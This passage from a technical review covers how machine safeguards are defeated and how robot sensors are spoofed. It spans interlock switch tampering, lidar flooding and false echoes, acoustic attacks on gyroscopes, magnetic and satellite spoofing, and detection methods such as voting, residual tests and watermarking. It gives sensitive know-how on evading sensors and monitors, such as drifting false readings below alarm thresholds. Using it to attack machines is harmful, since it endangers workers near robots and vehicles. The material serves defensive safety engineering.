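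ISO 14119 also limits what designers have to prevent. It defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, done by hand or with readily available objects such as coins, adhesive tape, wire, screwdrivers and spare counterparts. This definition excludes sabotage with specially made equipment. A gate switch also cannot prevent someone from bridging its wires inside the control cabinet, so the cabinet needs a lock and the electronics need tamper detection.

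### Checking whether the gate ever opens

The controller can also look for signals that don't match what the machine is doing. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article in a German newsletter on safety standards, recommends such plausibility tests, and DGUV advises manufacturers to check safeguards against the process sequence.

Suppose an operator brings a robot new parts through a gate every two hours. If the gate signal stays at "closed" through four deliveries, someone has probably defeated the switch. The controller can then keep the robot from starting until a person opens and closes the gate and the signal changes both times.

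This test works best against permanent defeats. An operator who puts a tongue in the switch for ten minutes and then restores the switch may produce the same signal pattern as someone opening and closing the gate. The test is also useful only when the gate is expected to open. If conveyors bring in the parts and the gate normally stays shut for weeks, an unchanged signal is little evidence of tampering. The controller could require a test opening at every shift change, but each one interrupts production, and operators who find the test annoying have a new reason to bypass it.

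### Removing the reason to defeat the gate

The 2006 study also recorded whether people could have done the job safely without defeating safeguards. People defeated safeguards on 82 of the 202 machines for work such as setup, programming or changing tools, and on 63 of these the manufacturer had provided no safe way to do that work. The same was true of 60 out of 100 machines in automatic operation. About half of all the machines carried a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements, which include guards that people can't easily bypass.

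The remedy is a special operating mode. One example is the slow mode for teaching positions, which is limited to 250 millimetres per second. A similar mode for clearing faults could let an operator move the arm slowly away from a jammed part with the gate open. Owners can add such modes to older machines. Under European law, a company that substantially modifies a machine can become its legal manufacturer, but DGUV says adding a mode that lowers the risk usually doesn't count as a substantial modification.

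A safe mode has to let operators do their work. Apfeld and colleagues describe computer-controlled lathes whose setup mode turned the workpiece too slowly for polishing with emery cloth, so operators defeated the guard and polished in automatic mode. A robot's speed limit of 250 millimetres per second could likewise lead operators to defeat a guard if a fault appears only at production speed. In that case, a window or camera that shows the fault clearly from outside the fence may be more useful than another mode.

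Designers can check in advance whether operators will have a reason to defeat a safeguard. *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011), from the insurers' research institute IFA, describes a method for listing, task by task, what an operator would gain by defeating the safeguard. The method assumes that the likelihood of defeat is proportional to the gain. ISO 14119 now has a clause on reducing the motivation to defeat interlocks and an annex on assessing that motivation.

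There is little evidence on how well such assessments work. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) reports a trial in which five safety practitioners applied a related tool to 18 machines in four Quebec factories. Their overall satisfaction score was 82%, but the trial didn't measure whether people defeated fewer safeguards afterwards.

### Would better switches be enough?

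The table of methods gives a rough upper limit on how many defeats better switches could prevent. High coding might have stopped the 31 defeats that used a spare counterpart or another object, and permanent fastening might have stopped the 61 in which someone removed the counterpart or the switch. Together that is 92 of 126, or 73%, which is a fair argument for spending money on switches.

The estimate assumes that people would have given up. If a machine has no safe way to clear a fault, the operator still has to clear it, and may remove a fence panel or bridge the wires instead. Apfeld and colleagues found that some people had spent up to three hours defeating a safeguard. They also found that a workaround for one task easily becomes permanent, as people didn't undo it for automatic operation in 69% of cases.

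DGUV's newer survey supports the same conclusion. Several years after the 2013 edition of ISO 14119, respondents still named movable guards as the safeguards people defeat most. DGUV had expected the standard to contribute greatly to reducing defeats, because tongue switches play a leading part in them. The result shows that a better standard for new switches takes a long time to change what happens in factories. It doesn't show that the standard failed, because many of the machines may have been older than it.

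Safe modes alone don't solve the problem. Of the 100 machines whose safeguards were defeated in automatic operation, 40 already had a safe solution. People complained that the guard blocked their view or slowed the work, and they saw little danger. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the hazard from the defeated safeguard at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. KANBrief therefore puts removing the incentive first, making defeat harder second and detecting it third. In the 2020–2022 survey, 72.4% of respondents wanted intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can distinguish people from machinery, and 66.9% wanted a clear commitment by management.

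The convenience measures will not deter a saboteur, who has a different motive, but they can make sabotage easier to notice. If operators have no reason to put a spare tongue in a switch, a supervisor who finds one will ask who put it there, whereas nobody will question it in a factory where one machine in ten has a permanently defeated safeguard.

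## How sensors are made to report false readings

Sensor spoofing uses light, sound, magnetic fields or radio signals to make a sensor report false readings. It can be done from a distance, often without leaving a trace, whereas fooling a gate switch with a spare tongue requires someone at the gate. A software check has no basis for rejecting a false reading that looks normal.

### From a physical quantity to a number

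An electronic sensor turns a physical quantity into a number in several stages, and a false signal can enter at most of them.

| Stage | What it does | How a false signal gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Transducer | Turns light, movement or a magnetic field into a small voltage | An outside source excites it as the real quantity would |
| Wiring and amplifier | Carry and enlarge the voltage | Radio waves induce a voltage in the wires; distortion turns a fast vibration into a steady offset |
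| Low-pass filter | Weakens fast fluctuations | Strong fluctuations partly survive, and a steady offset passes unchanged |
| Sampler and converter | Read the voltage at intervals and turn each reading into a number | Fluctuations too fast for the sampling rate look like slow ones |

Cryptography can protect a sensor's reading once it has been digitized, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, point out that nothing can authenticate the measurement itself. Light and vibration carry no cryptographic signature, and *Sensor Security* (2022) adds that the transducer converts a fake input just as it converts a real one. Putting all the sensor's stages on one chip with an encrypted output doesn't solve this, because sound still reaches the moving parts inside. Acoustic attacks have worked on such chips.

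The amplifier contributes to the false reading because it distorts its input slightly instead of only multiplying it by a constant. Suppose an input *v* produces an output of *v* + 0.1*v*², and an attacker adds a fast vibration that swings between −1 and +1 volt. The vibration averages zero, but its square is never negative, so the output averages 0.05 volts. The filter then removes the vibration and leaves the 0.05 volts, which the controller reads as a steady acceleration or rotation.

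### Blinding a sensor and controlling it

An attacker can blind a sensor by drowning out the real signal, so that the sensor reports noise, its maximum value or nothing. Controlling the sensor, which means choosing the false value it reports, is harder. *Light Commands* (2020) recounts how researchers blinded cameras and lidars with strong light, and later made a lidar register a nonexistent object by sending it precisely controlled pulses. Another group used light to spoof the sensors that count drops of medication in infusion pumps.

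Lidars measure distance with laser pulses. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), blinding a lidar is straightforward but usually causes an abrupt change in the number of measured points. Placing false points requires precise aim, tight timing and a signal that reaches the sensor continuously, which is hard to maintain when the robot is moving.

Blinding a sensor can still hide a person if the controller takes a missing echo to mean that nobody is there. A controller that treats a missing signal as a fault will stop the robot, so the attacker only interrupts production.

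### False echoes in a lidar

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance to the object is

d = ct/2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, and *t* is the time until the echo returns. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. An echo after 100 nanoseconds means an object 15 metres away. If a false pulse arrives 20 nanoseconds before the real echo and the lidar accepts it, the object appears at 12 metres, or 3 metres nearer. A late pulse makes it appear farther away.

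An attacker who records a lidar's pulses and sends them back can only add delay, so the false object can't appear nearer than the attacker. To make it appear nearer, the attacker must predict when the lidar will fire and in which direction. This is possible with older models, which scan in a fixed pattern, but not with the many newer ones that vary their timing at random.

Making a sensor report an obstacle that isn't there is mostly a nuisance for a robot arm, because the arm stops. If it happens every day, though, operators may switch off the sensor. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes that researchers generally consider hiding a real object more dangerous, because it is more likely to cause fatal collisions.

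An attacker can hide an object from a lidar in at least two ways. *You Can't See Me* (2022) exploited the fact that lidars discard echoes from closer than a minimum distance. The researchers produced strong false echoes inside that distance, so the lidar kept these instead of the weaker real ones, then discarded them as too close. The other method, which doesn't need exact timing, is to flood the receiver with pulses so that the lidar measures random distances instead of the real ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise, from which software that has only the measured points can't recover the scene.

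### The road tests of 2025

Flooding had worked only at short range and low speed until Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tried it on a private test road for *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h and began the attack from about 110 metres away. They used about $2,300 of off-the-shelf parts, plus roughly $11,000 of laboratory instruments and a laptop.

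The tests used one lidar without coded pulses and one that codes its pulses to recognise its own echoes. The table shows the results at 60 km/h and how often the detection software found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Uncoded lidar: attack success | Uncoded: detected without attack | Coded lidar: attack success | Coded: detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
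| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |

The result for the uncoded lidar is convincing. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, and the attack hid the pedestrian until the car was almost that close. The result for the coded lidar is harder to judge because, at 20 to 30 metres, its software detected the pedestrian only about half the time even without an attack. The 50% success rate at that range may therefore not be due to the attack at all.

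The team also attacked a small vehicle driven by open-source software. Normally the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car, but during the attack it drove into it, at a speed the team had limited to 5 km/h. No one has shown the same crash at high speed with the software in control, and commercial driverless cars may have defences that the test vehicle lacked.

An attacker can also mislead a mobile robot about its position. Many of these robots locate themselves by matching lidar measurements to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) shifted a ground robot's estimated position by several metres. In the physical tests, removing points from the lidar data worked better than adding them, partly because the attackers could inject false points into only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers. A later version, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three positioning programs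 in indoor spaces with many distinctive features. That experiment recorded data from a sensor rig and did not steer a robot. If a robot sets its speed limit by location, an error of several metres could let it drive fast among people.

### Coded pulses and narrow filters

Pulse coding was originally a way to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other. The lidar sends two pulses separated by a random interval, such as 300 nanoseconds, and accepts only pairs of echoes with the same interval. An attacker can defeat this without knowing the interval by flooding the receiver with false pulses. The receiver has to allow a small timing error, so if the false pulses are dense enough, two of them will always be close enough to the right interval to be accepted.

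Sato and colleagues tested this attack in the laboratory by flooding two coded lidars with laser pulses. An ordinary flood removed at most about 20% of the points in the targeted area, because the attacker's laser overheated and lost power at high pulse rates. An improved version, which gave the laser time to cool, removed 96% on one model and 100% on the other. Coding made the attack harder but didn't stop it on these two models. A third model used such a simple code that the ordinary flood was enough.

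A longer code would be harder to match by chance. But doubling the number of pulses doubles the laser power, which the eye-safety limit may not allow. The manufacturer could split the same energy over more pulses, but this would shorten the range. For an object wider than the beam, the echo's strength falls with the square of the distance, so halving the energy of each pulse cuts a 100-metre range to about 71 metres.

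Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, avoid adding pulses by varying their strength as well. Their lidar chip is designed to accept a pair of echoes only if

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε.

Here Δt is the interval between the two pulses sent, *r* is the ratio of their strengths, the primes mark the values received, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. The echoes keep the same ratio because both pulses hit the same object. If the lidar sends pulses with strengths 5 and 3 and 1% of the light returns, the echoes have strengths 0.05 and 0.03, which is still 5 to 3. The ratio is not preserved if the light is strong enough to saturate the receiver.

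In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the method preserved 73% of the measurements during a flood, while none survived without it. However, the researchers had not yet run the complete method on the chip. They scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength check to the recordings afterwards. They tested only one kind of attack, indoors, and state that an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require other defences. The loss of the remaining 27% also matters for a safety function, because the system could still miss a person if the chain treats lost measurements as free space.

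Another proposed defense is to switch the laser off at random moments. Any pulse that arrives during a pause must come from another source. Shoukry and colleagues proposed this method, called PyCRA, for sensors in general, but Shin and colleagues later showed that an attacker can stop transmitting quickly enough to avoid detection unless the sensor samples impractically fast.

Most lidars also have an optical filter that passes only a narrow band of wavelengths around that of their laser. The filter blocks most sunlight and lamplight, and an attacker has to use a laser of matching wavelength to get through it. The filter can't be extremely narrow, because lasers change wavelength as they warm up. Sato and colleagues cite a shift of 3 nanometres per 10 °C for the laser diode they used. At that rate, a lidar that works from 0 to 40 °C needs a filter at least 12 nanometres wide, or a way to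 keep its laser at a constant temperature.

None of these measures helps against mirrors. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to redirect a lidar's beam, which hid real objects and created plausible false ones. The echoes come from the lidar's own laser, so they have the right wavelength and would carry the right code.

### Have certified safety scanners been tested?

The lidars in these experiments were made for cars and navigation. Factories protect people with safety laser scanners, which use the same principle but must meet a stricter standard and switch off their outputs when something enters a defined zone. There seems to be no published spoofing test of a certified scanner.

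The certification tests deal with accidental interference. For light curtains, the IEC (2020) standard specifies tests with incandescent lamps, fluorescent lamps and flashing beacons. The IEC's 2025 standard for safety scanners, IEC 61496-3, also includes a test with a second scanner of identical design. This test comes closest to an attack because the second scanner sends the same kind of pulse at the same wavelength, but it doesn't aim or time its pulses to deceive the first. The scanner standard has no requirements or tests for outdoor use, and it warns that a scanner may miss objects that reflect like a mirror.

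Some of its requirements could still help against an attacker. In the higher of the two classes it covers, a scanner with a rotating mirror can check itself by measuring a reference object at a known position during its scan. An optional function, reference boundary monitoring, similarly checks measurements against a fixed boundary such as a wall. To hide a person in front of that wall, an attacker would have to reproduce the wall's distance at every angle the person covers, and injecting many random distances would probably stop the robot. This is reasonable to expect, but only an experiment could confirm it.

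*Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes the only published attack involving safety-rated scanners on a mobile robot. The attackers used default passwords to change the program in the safety controller, without interfering with the scanners' optics. The robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw.

### Sound against motion sensors

Drones, walking robots and machines that balance on two wheels need gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure how they are turning and accelerating. These sensors are built on chips, with moving parts thinner than a hair. In a gyroscope, a tiny mass vibrates continuously. When the chip rotates, the mass also swings sideways, and the circuit measures this movement to find the rate of rotation.

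Sound can also move the mass. The effect is strongest at the mass's resonant frequency, where each push adds to the last, as on a swing. If resonance amplifies the movement 100 times, sound at a frequency 5% higher is amplified only about 10 times, so the attacker has to match the resonant frequency fairly closely.

The sampler can then turn this fast vibration into what looks like slow movement, an effect called aliasing. Take a vibration of 5,001 Hz and a sensor that samples 1,000 times a second. At sample number *k*, the vibration has the value

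cos(2π · 5001 · k/1000) = cos(2π · 5k + 2π · k/1000) = cos(2π · k/1000).

A 5,001 Hz vibration sampled 1,000 times a second completes five full cycles and a thousandth of another between consecutive samples. The samples don't register the full cycles, so they look the same as samples of a 1 Hz vibration. A robot would treat this as slow rocking and try to correct it. At exactly 5,000 Hz, every sample would fall at the same point in the vibration's cycle, and the sensor would report a steady rotation.

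Son, Shin and colleagues used sound to attack drone gyroscopes in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), which *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) credits as the first acoustic attack of this kind. They tested 15 gyroscope models and could make seven resonate using an ordinary loudspeaker. They then attacked two drones that had vulnerable gyroscopes, and one crashed in all 20 trials.

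That attack essentially blinded the gyroscope. Two years later, *WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) went further, testing 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers and showing that sound could bias the output of 15 and control that of 13. *Siren Song* (2025), which used sound to falsify the position tracking of virtual-reality headsets, explains the two weaknesses behind these results. Biasing relies on aliasing in the sampler, while control relies on an amplifier that produces a constant offset in response to a strong vibration, much like the distortion in the earlier example.

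Steering a machine this way is still difficult. Whether a 5,000 Hz vibration looks like a rotation to the left or to the right depends on when in each cycle the sensor samples it. If the sensor's clock is wrong by just 0.01%, the false reading switches from one direction to the other and back every two seconds. *Banshee* (2026) reported this problem in an attack on a drone's motorised camera mount. Sound could move the camera, but the direction depended on the timing between the sound and the gyroscope's sampling. A person standing next to a robot arm or a walking robot may still be hurt whichever way it lurches.

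### Damping, filtering and random sampling

The simplest protection is to keep the sound out. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) reviews the options, which include foam, isolating boxes, cloth made of fine metal fibres, and tiny structures built into the sensor's package. Foam can protect robots that are already in use, but it adds bulk to a part whose main advantages are its small size, low weight and low price. The smaller options avoid this bulk, although the researchers behind one of them had mainly studied mechanical vibration rather than sound.

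A low-pass filter in front of the sampler reduces aliasing. A simple filter designed to pass movements up to 100 Hz weakens a 5,001 Hz vibration by a factor of 50. If resonance has already amplified the vibration 100 times, the filtered signal is still twice as strong as the original vibration. A steeper filter removes more of the vibration but delays the reading, which makes it harder for a robot to balance.

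Trippel and colleagues proposed sampling at random times, because aliasing produces a false slow movement only when samples are taken at regular intervals. If each sample is randomly shifted by up to one vibration period early or late, the samples catch the vibration at random points and the false movement becomes noise. The controller can reduce this noise by averaging, but this takes time. Averaging 100 samples reduces the noise to a tenth and takes a tenth of a second at 1,000 samples a second. Random sampling doesn't remove an offset from the amplifier, because the offset is already in the voltage when it is sampled. Preventing the offset requires an amplifier that can handle the strongest vibration without distortion, and in most cases a new chip.

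### Magnetic position and wheel-speed sensors

Many robot joints measure their angle with a small magnet on a shaft and a chip that senses the direction of its field. A second magnet nearby changes the direction the chip measures. If the second magnet's field at the chip is a tenth as strong as the first's and at right angles to it, the reading is wrong by 5.7 degrees. On a sensor at the joint itself, this error shifts the end of a one-metre arm by 10 centimetres. If the sensor is on the motor and a gearbox reduces the movement by a factor of 100, the shift is only 1 millimetre.

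Wheel-speed sensors often count the teeth of a metal ring as they pass a magnetic pickup. Shoukry and colleagues showed in 2013, with equipment from a car's anti-lock brakes, that a magnetic device placed next to the pickup can replace the real count with a false one. If a mobile robot's sensor counts too few teeth, the robot can exceed its speed limit while reporting a speed within it.

The attacker has to be close to the sensor or leave a device on the machine, since the field of a small magnet falls to an eighth when the distance doubles. A shield of soft magnetic metal diverts outside fields around the sensor, but it adds weight, can't cover the side that faces the shaft or the toothed ring, and can be saturated by a strong enough magnet. Some chips instead compare two sensing elements a few millimetres apart, which cancels any outside field that affects both equally. A magnet held right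 beside the chip affects them unequally, so part of the error remains.

### Satellite positioning

Delivery robots and driverless tractors often find their position from satellite signals, which are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground. A nearby transmitter can drown out the signals, or imitate them and lead the receiver to a false position. The receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing how long the signal takes to arrive. A timing error of 20 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 6 metres, compared with 3 metres for a lidar, whose light travels to the target and back.

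A satellite navigation signal, unlike a vibration or an echo from a wall, carries a message that its sender can sign. Galileo, the European system, put signed navigation messages into regular service in 2025. A receiver that supports them can reject forged messages, but it can't verify a message until the satellites broadcast the key about half a minute later. A robot moving at walking pace covers about 40 metres in that time.

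The signature covers the message's content but not its arrival time. An attacker who records the genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay therefore shifts the calculated position, even though every signature remains valid.

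## Detecting false readings, and the limits of detection

A replayed satellite signal with a valid signature looks genuine to the receiver, but the robot's wheels may show that it hasn't moved. Contradictions like this are the main way to catch a false reading that gets past prevention. The robot can compare a sensor with other sensors or with a prediction of its own motion. It can also make a small random change and check that the sensor responds. These checks don't detect an attacker who keeps everything consistent, and control theorists have worked out fairly exactly when this is possible.

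### Three sensors and a vote

Suppose three sensors measure the angle of the same joint, which stands at 30 degrees. Someone spoofs one of them, and the readings are 30.1, 29.9 and 55. The average is 38.3, more than 8 degrees too high. Taking the middle value, a simple form of voting, gives 30.1, which is close to the true angle and would not change even if the false reading were 55,000.

If the attacker spoofs two sensors, the readings might be 30, 55 and 55. The middle value is now 55, and the vote discards 30, the only correct reading.

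A robot arm doesn't have to vote, because it can stop whenever its sensors disagree.

| Sensors spoofed (of three) | Take the middle value | Stop on any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One | Correct angle | Arm stops |
| Two, with matching values | False angle | Arm stops |
| Three, with matching values | False angle | False angle |

Stopping when sensors disagree is the safer rule for a robot arm, but it lets anyone who can spoof one sensor halt production. A flying drone can't use this rule because switching off its motors is unsafe. It has to determine which readings are true, which requires more uncompromised sensors than stopping does.

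### Why half the sensors is the limit

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a general version of the voting result. They describe a machine by two equations:

x(t+1) = A·x(t)  and  y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t).

Here *x* is the state, such as positions and speeds, and *y* contains the readings of *p* sensors. *A* describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and *C* describes what each sensor measures. The attack is *e*, which is zero for an untouched sensor and can be anything for an attacked one. (Known motor commands can be added without changing the result.)

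No method can guarantee recovery of the state if the attacker controls half or more of the sensors. For almost all choices of *A* and *C*, the state can be recovered if fewer than half are attacked, which means at most one sensor out of three or four, or two out of five or six.

The proof shows that two different states can explain the same readings. If four sensors measure the angle of one joint, and two read 30 degrees while two read 55, the joint could be at 30 with the second pair spoofed or at 55 with the first pair spoofed. Both cases involve two attacked sensors and produce identical data, so no calculation can tell them apart. In general, a machine can tolerate *q* attacked sensors only if any two different states would produce different readings, at some point in time, on more than 2*q* sensors. If two states differ on only 2*q* sensors, an attacker can create the same ambiguity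 by falsifying *q* of them.

This condition matters more to a designer than the headline figure, because some sensors can't help check others. Suppose a cart has one position sensor and four speed sensors. When it coasts along a track, its speed is the same wherever it started, so only the position sensor can tell two starting points apart. Despite having five sensors, the cart can't tolerate an attack on its position sensor. "Almost all" systems do better, but simple machines like this one are exceptions.

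Fawzi and colleagues found that feedback can help. If a local controller with trustworthy readings steers the cart towards a target, the cart's speed depends on its distance from the target, so the speed sensors also provide information about position. They proved that a designer can usually choose a controller that lets the machine tolerate the maximum possible number of attacks, while still setting its response speed almost freely.

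The theorem assumes an exactly known linear system without noise, and no robot arm fits that description. It also assumes that the attacker keeps to the same set of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues argue that taking over a sensor is slow compared with the calculation. This is reasonable for hacked sensors, but less so for a beam of light that can be swung from one sensor to another. Other assumptions favour the attacker. The theorem allows false readings of any size and robots in any state, whereas a real controller can reject a reading of 400 degrees from a joint with a range of 170 degrees.

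Finding the attacked sensors can also take too long. The exact method searches for the smallest set of attacked sensors that explains the data. There are 4,096 possible sets with 12 sensors and about a trillion with 40. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of attacked sensors, but it may tolerate fewer attacks.

A robot can sometimes stay safe at this limit even if it can't determine its exact state. In *Secure Safety Filter*, a drone stayed safe with half of its sensor units under attack.

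### Identical sensors fail together

The number of sensors is a useful measure of protection only if an attacker has to interfere with each one separately. One magnet can distort the readings of three identical magnetic sensors on the same shaft, and one tone can make three identical gyroscopes resonate. All three readings are then wrong by a similar amount, so voting doesn't detect the error. For such an attack, β, the common-cause fraction in the reliability calculation, is close to 100%.

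Sensors that use different physical principles are harder to fool together. An arm might have an optical encoder on the motor, a magnetic sensor at the joint and a gyroscope on the forearm. A magnet doesn't affect the optical disc, so an attacker needs different equipment for each sensor and must also make the errors match. Mobile robots can also compare different types of sensors. GPS World describes a University of Texas test vehicle that checks satellite signals against inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own movement and don't receive radio signals.

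*A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020) points out that sensors with different working principles can still share a weakness, because they often have a similar amplifier, filter and sampler behind the sensing element. It compares an attack that used radio waves to put false sound into a microphone with the later use of sound against accelerometers. In both cases, a filter let through a fast signal and the sampler turned it into a slow one. A designer who wants independent sensors therefore has to look at the circuits and cables as well.

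Different sensors also rarely measure the same thing. A gyroscope measures how fast the forearm turns, while an encoder measures an angle, so the controller needs a model of the arm to compare their readings.

### The residual test and slow deception

The model predicts what each sensor should report. The residual is the difference between the reading *y* and the prediction ŷ:

r = y − ŷ.

In the simplest test, the controller raises an alarm if the size of *r* exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to allow for noise and model errors, and an attacker can exploit this allowance.

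Suppose the threshold is 0.5 degrees, and a joint stands still at 30 degrees with its brakes on. An attacker adds 0.4 degrees to the reading in the first cycle, 0.8 in the second, and so on. The table compares a model that restarts from each new reading with one that ignores readings after the start and continues from its own previous estimates.

| Cycle | Reading | Restarted model: prediction | Restarted model: residual | Model with history: prediction | Model with history: residual |
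|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 30.4 | 0.4 | 30.0 | 0.8 (alarm) |
| 3 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 0.4 | 30.0 | 1.2 (alarm) |
| 100 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 0.4 | 30.0 | 40.0 (alarm) |

The restarted model accepts every step because it uses each false reading as the starting point for its next prediction. After 100 cycles, the reading is wrong by 40 degrees and the alarm has not sounded. If the brakes are off and the controller is set to hold the joint at 30 degrees, it will turn the real arm the other way to compensate. At 100 cycles per second, the end of a one-metre arm would travel about 70 centimetres in one second.

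The model with its own history detects the attack in the second cycle, but its errors also add up. If slightly wrong values for friction or tool weight add an error of 0.01 degrees per cycle, the model will raise a false alarm after about 50 cycles, or half a second.

Engineers usually compromise by correcting the prediction each cycle by a fraction *L* of the residual. If the reading drifts by a steady *d* degrees per cycle, the residual then climbs towards

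d/L.

With *L* = 1 (the restarted model), a drift of 0.4 degrees per cycle gives a residual of 0.4. With *L* = 0.1, the same drift pushes the residual towards 4 and triggers the alarm in the second cycle. To stay below the threshold, the attacker must keep the drift under 0.05 degrees per cycle, so a 40-degree error takes at least 8 seconds instead of one. With *L* = 0.01, it takes at least 80 seconds. However, the same formula applies to the model's own errors. A model error of 0.01 degrees per cycle gives a residual of 0.1 when *L* is 0.1, which is below the threshold, but a residual of 1 when *L* is 0.01, which triggers the alarm without any attack.

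A cumulative-sum test can also catch small errors that persist. Each cycle, it adds the size of the residual to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, resetting the total to zero if it goes negative. With an allowance of 0.1 and an alarm level of 2, a constant residual of 0.4 triggers the alarm in the seventh cycle. An attacker who knows the allowance can avoid the alarm by keeping the residual at 0.1, and the error will still reach 10 degrees in 100 cycles if the model restarts from each reading.

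These methods all force an attacker who falsifies readings gradually to do so more slowly. This helps if the robot regularly gets a trustworthy reading from another source, such as a mechanical reference switch that the arm passes once a minute.

### Attacks that no monitor can detect

Some attacks don't need the threshold's allowance, because their readings are exactly those of a machine working normally. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define an attack *u* as undetectable if

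y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t.

The left side is the readings from a machine that starts in state x₁ and is under attack. The right side is the readings from the same machine when it starts in another state, x₂, and is not under attack. If the two sides are always equal, a monitor that uses only the readings cannot detect the attack.

If a mobile robot measures its position with a single sensor, and an attacker adds one metre to every reading from the moment the robot is switched on, the readings are the same as those of an unattacked robot that started one metre further along. Four speed sensors wouldn't reveal the attack, because both robots move at the same speed. A camera that recognises a mark on the wall would reveal it, unless the camera were spoofed too.

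Pasqualetti and colleagues compare monitors that examine each instant separately with monitors that also use the machine's equations of motion. The first kind can't detect an attack that changes only the motion, because the readings remain consistent with one another. The second kind is much harder to evade, because the false readings must always follow a physically possible course. To avoid detection, the attacker must confine the attack's effects to what control theorists call zero dynamics, movements inside the system that don't affect the readings.

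A designer can calculate how many signals an attacker must control to remain undetected. Identifying the false signals is harder than detecting that something is wrong. The paper shows that an attacker who controls *k* signals can prevent identification if some undetectable attack needs at most 2*k* signals. With three sensors on one joint, an undetectable attack needs all three, so controlling two is enough to prevent the robot from identifying the false readings. This agrees with the voting table.

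The theory assumes an attacker who knows the complete model and the machine's exact state at all times, and who has unlimited computing power. Someone pointing a loudspeaker at a robot has far less control. But the theory also leaves out noise, which Pasqualetti and colleagues note gives an attacker more opportunities, since a false signal can also be hidden by making it resemble the noise.

### Adding a random movement

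In a replay attack, someone records a sensor's normal readings and plays them back while the machine does something else. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* points out that the attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the machine. If the machine's normal operation is steady, the residual stays small because the recording came from the real machine.

Mo and Sinopoli proposed a countermeasure in 2009 that became known as physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to its motor commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. Suppose it moves an arm 0.05 degrees up or down at random ten times a second. If an attacker replays yesterday's readings, they will show yesterday's movements instead of today's. Each recorded movement matches the direction of the current one half the time, so the chance that ten in a row match is 1 in 1,024. Real sensors are noisy,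 so a detector has to test for the pattern statistically over a longer period. If the movements are half as large, it needs about four times as many of them.

The nudges make the arm less accurate and wear its gears. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) gives a method for finding the best balance between detection and control performance while the machine is running, even if the machine's properties are unknown at first. They proved that the method converges on the best watermark and tried it on a numerical example and an industrial process, but not on a robot. According to *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020), switching the watermark on only periodically also reduces these effects. Some designs add the watermark to the readings before transmission and remove it before they reach the controller, so it doesn't disturb the motion. But such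 a watermark protects only the transmission, because a reading that light or sound has already falsified receives the same mark as a true one.

Watermarking the motion has a similar gap. If the robot moves forward by a centimetre, its position reading rises by a centimetre, even if someone has added a metre to it. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that this holds for every undetectable attack on a linear system. The response to the test signal and the effect of the attack add together, so the attacker doesn't need to know the test signal. The researchers conclude that replay attacks, which watermarking can detect, are not the worst case.

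Detecting the worst case requires changing the system itself, as with the extra camera for the mobile robot. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) uses auxiliary systems to expose attacks that would otherwise remain within the zero dynamics.

### PyCRA: switching the sensor off at random

Lidars, ultrasonic sensors and some wheel-speed sensors send out energy and measure what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, which stops these emissions at random moments, usually for a few milliseconds, and treats any signal the sensor still receives as an attack.

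An attacker who notices that the sensor has stopped transmitting will try to stop too, but no transmitter can stop instantly, so PyCRA looks for the attacker's fading signal. The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, so PyCRA predicts how it should fade, subtracts that prediction from the measured signal, and averages the squared difference over the silent period. In one example, the sensor's signal faded about 15 times more slowly than the attacker's, and PyCRA still detected the attack.

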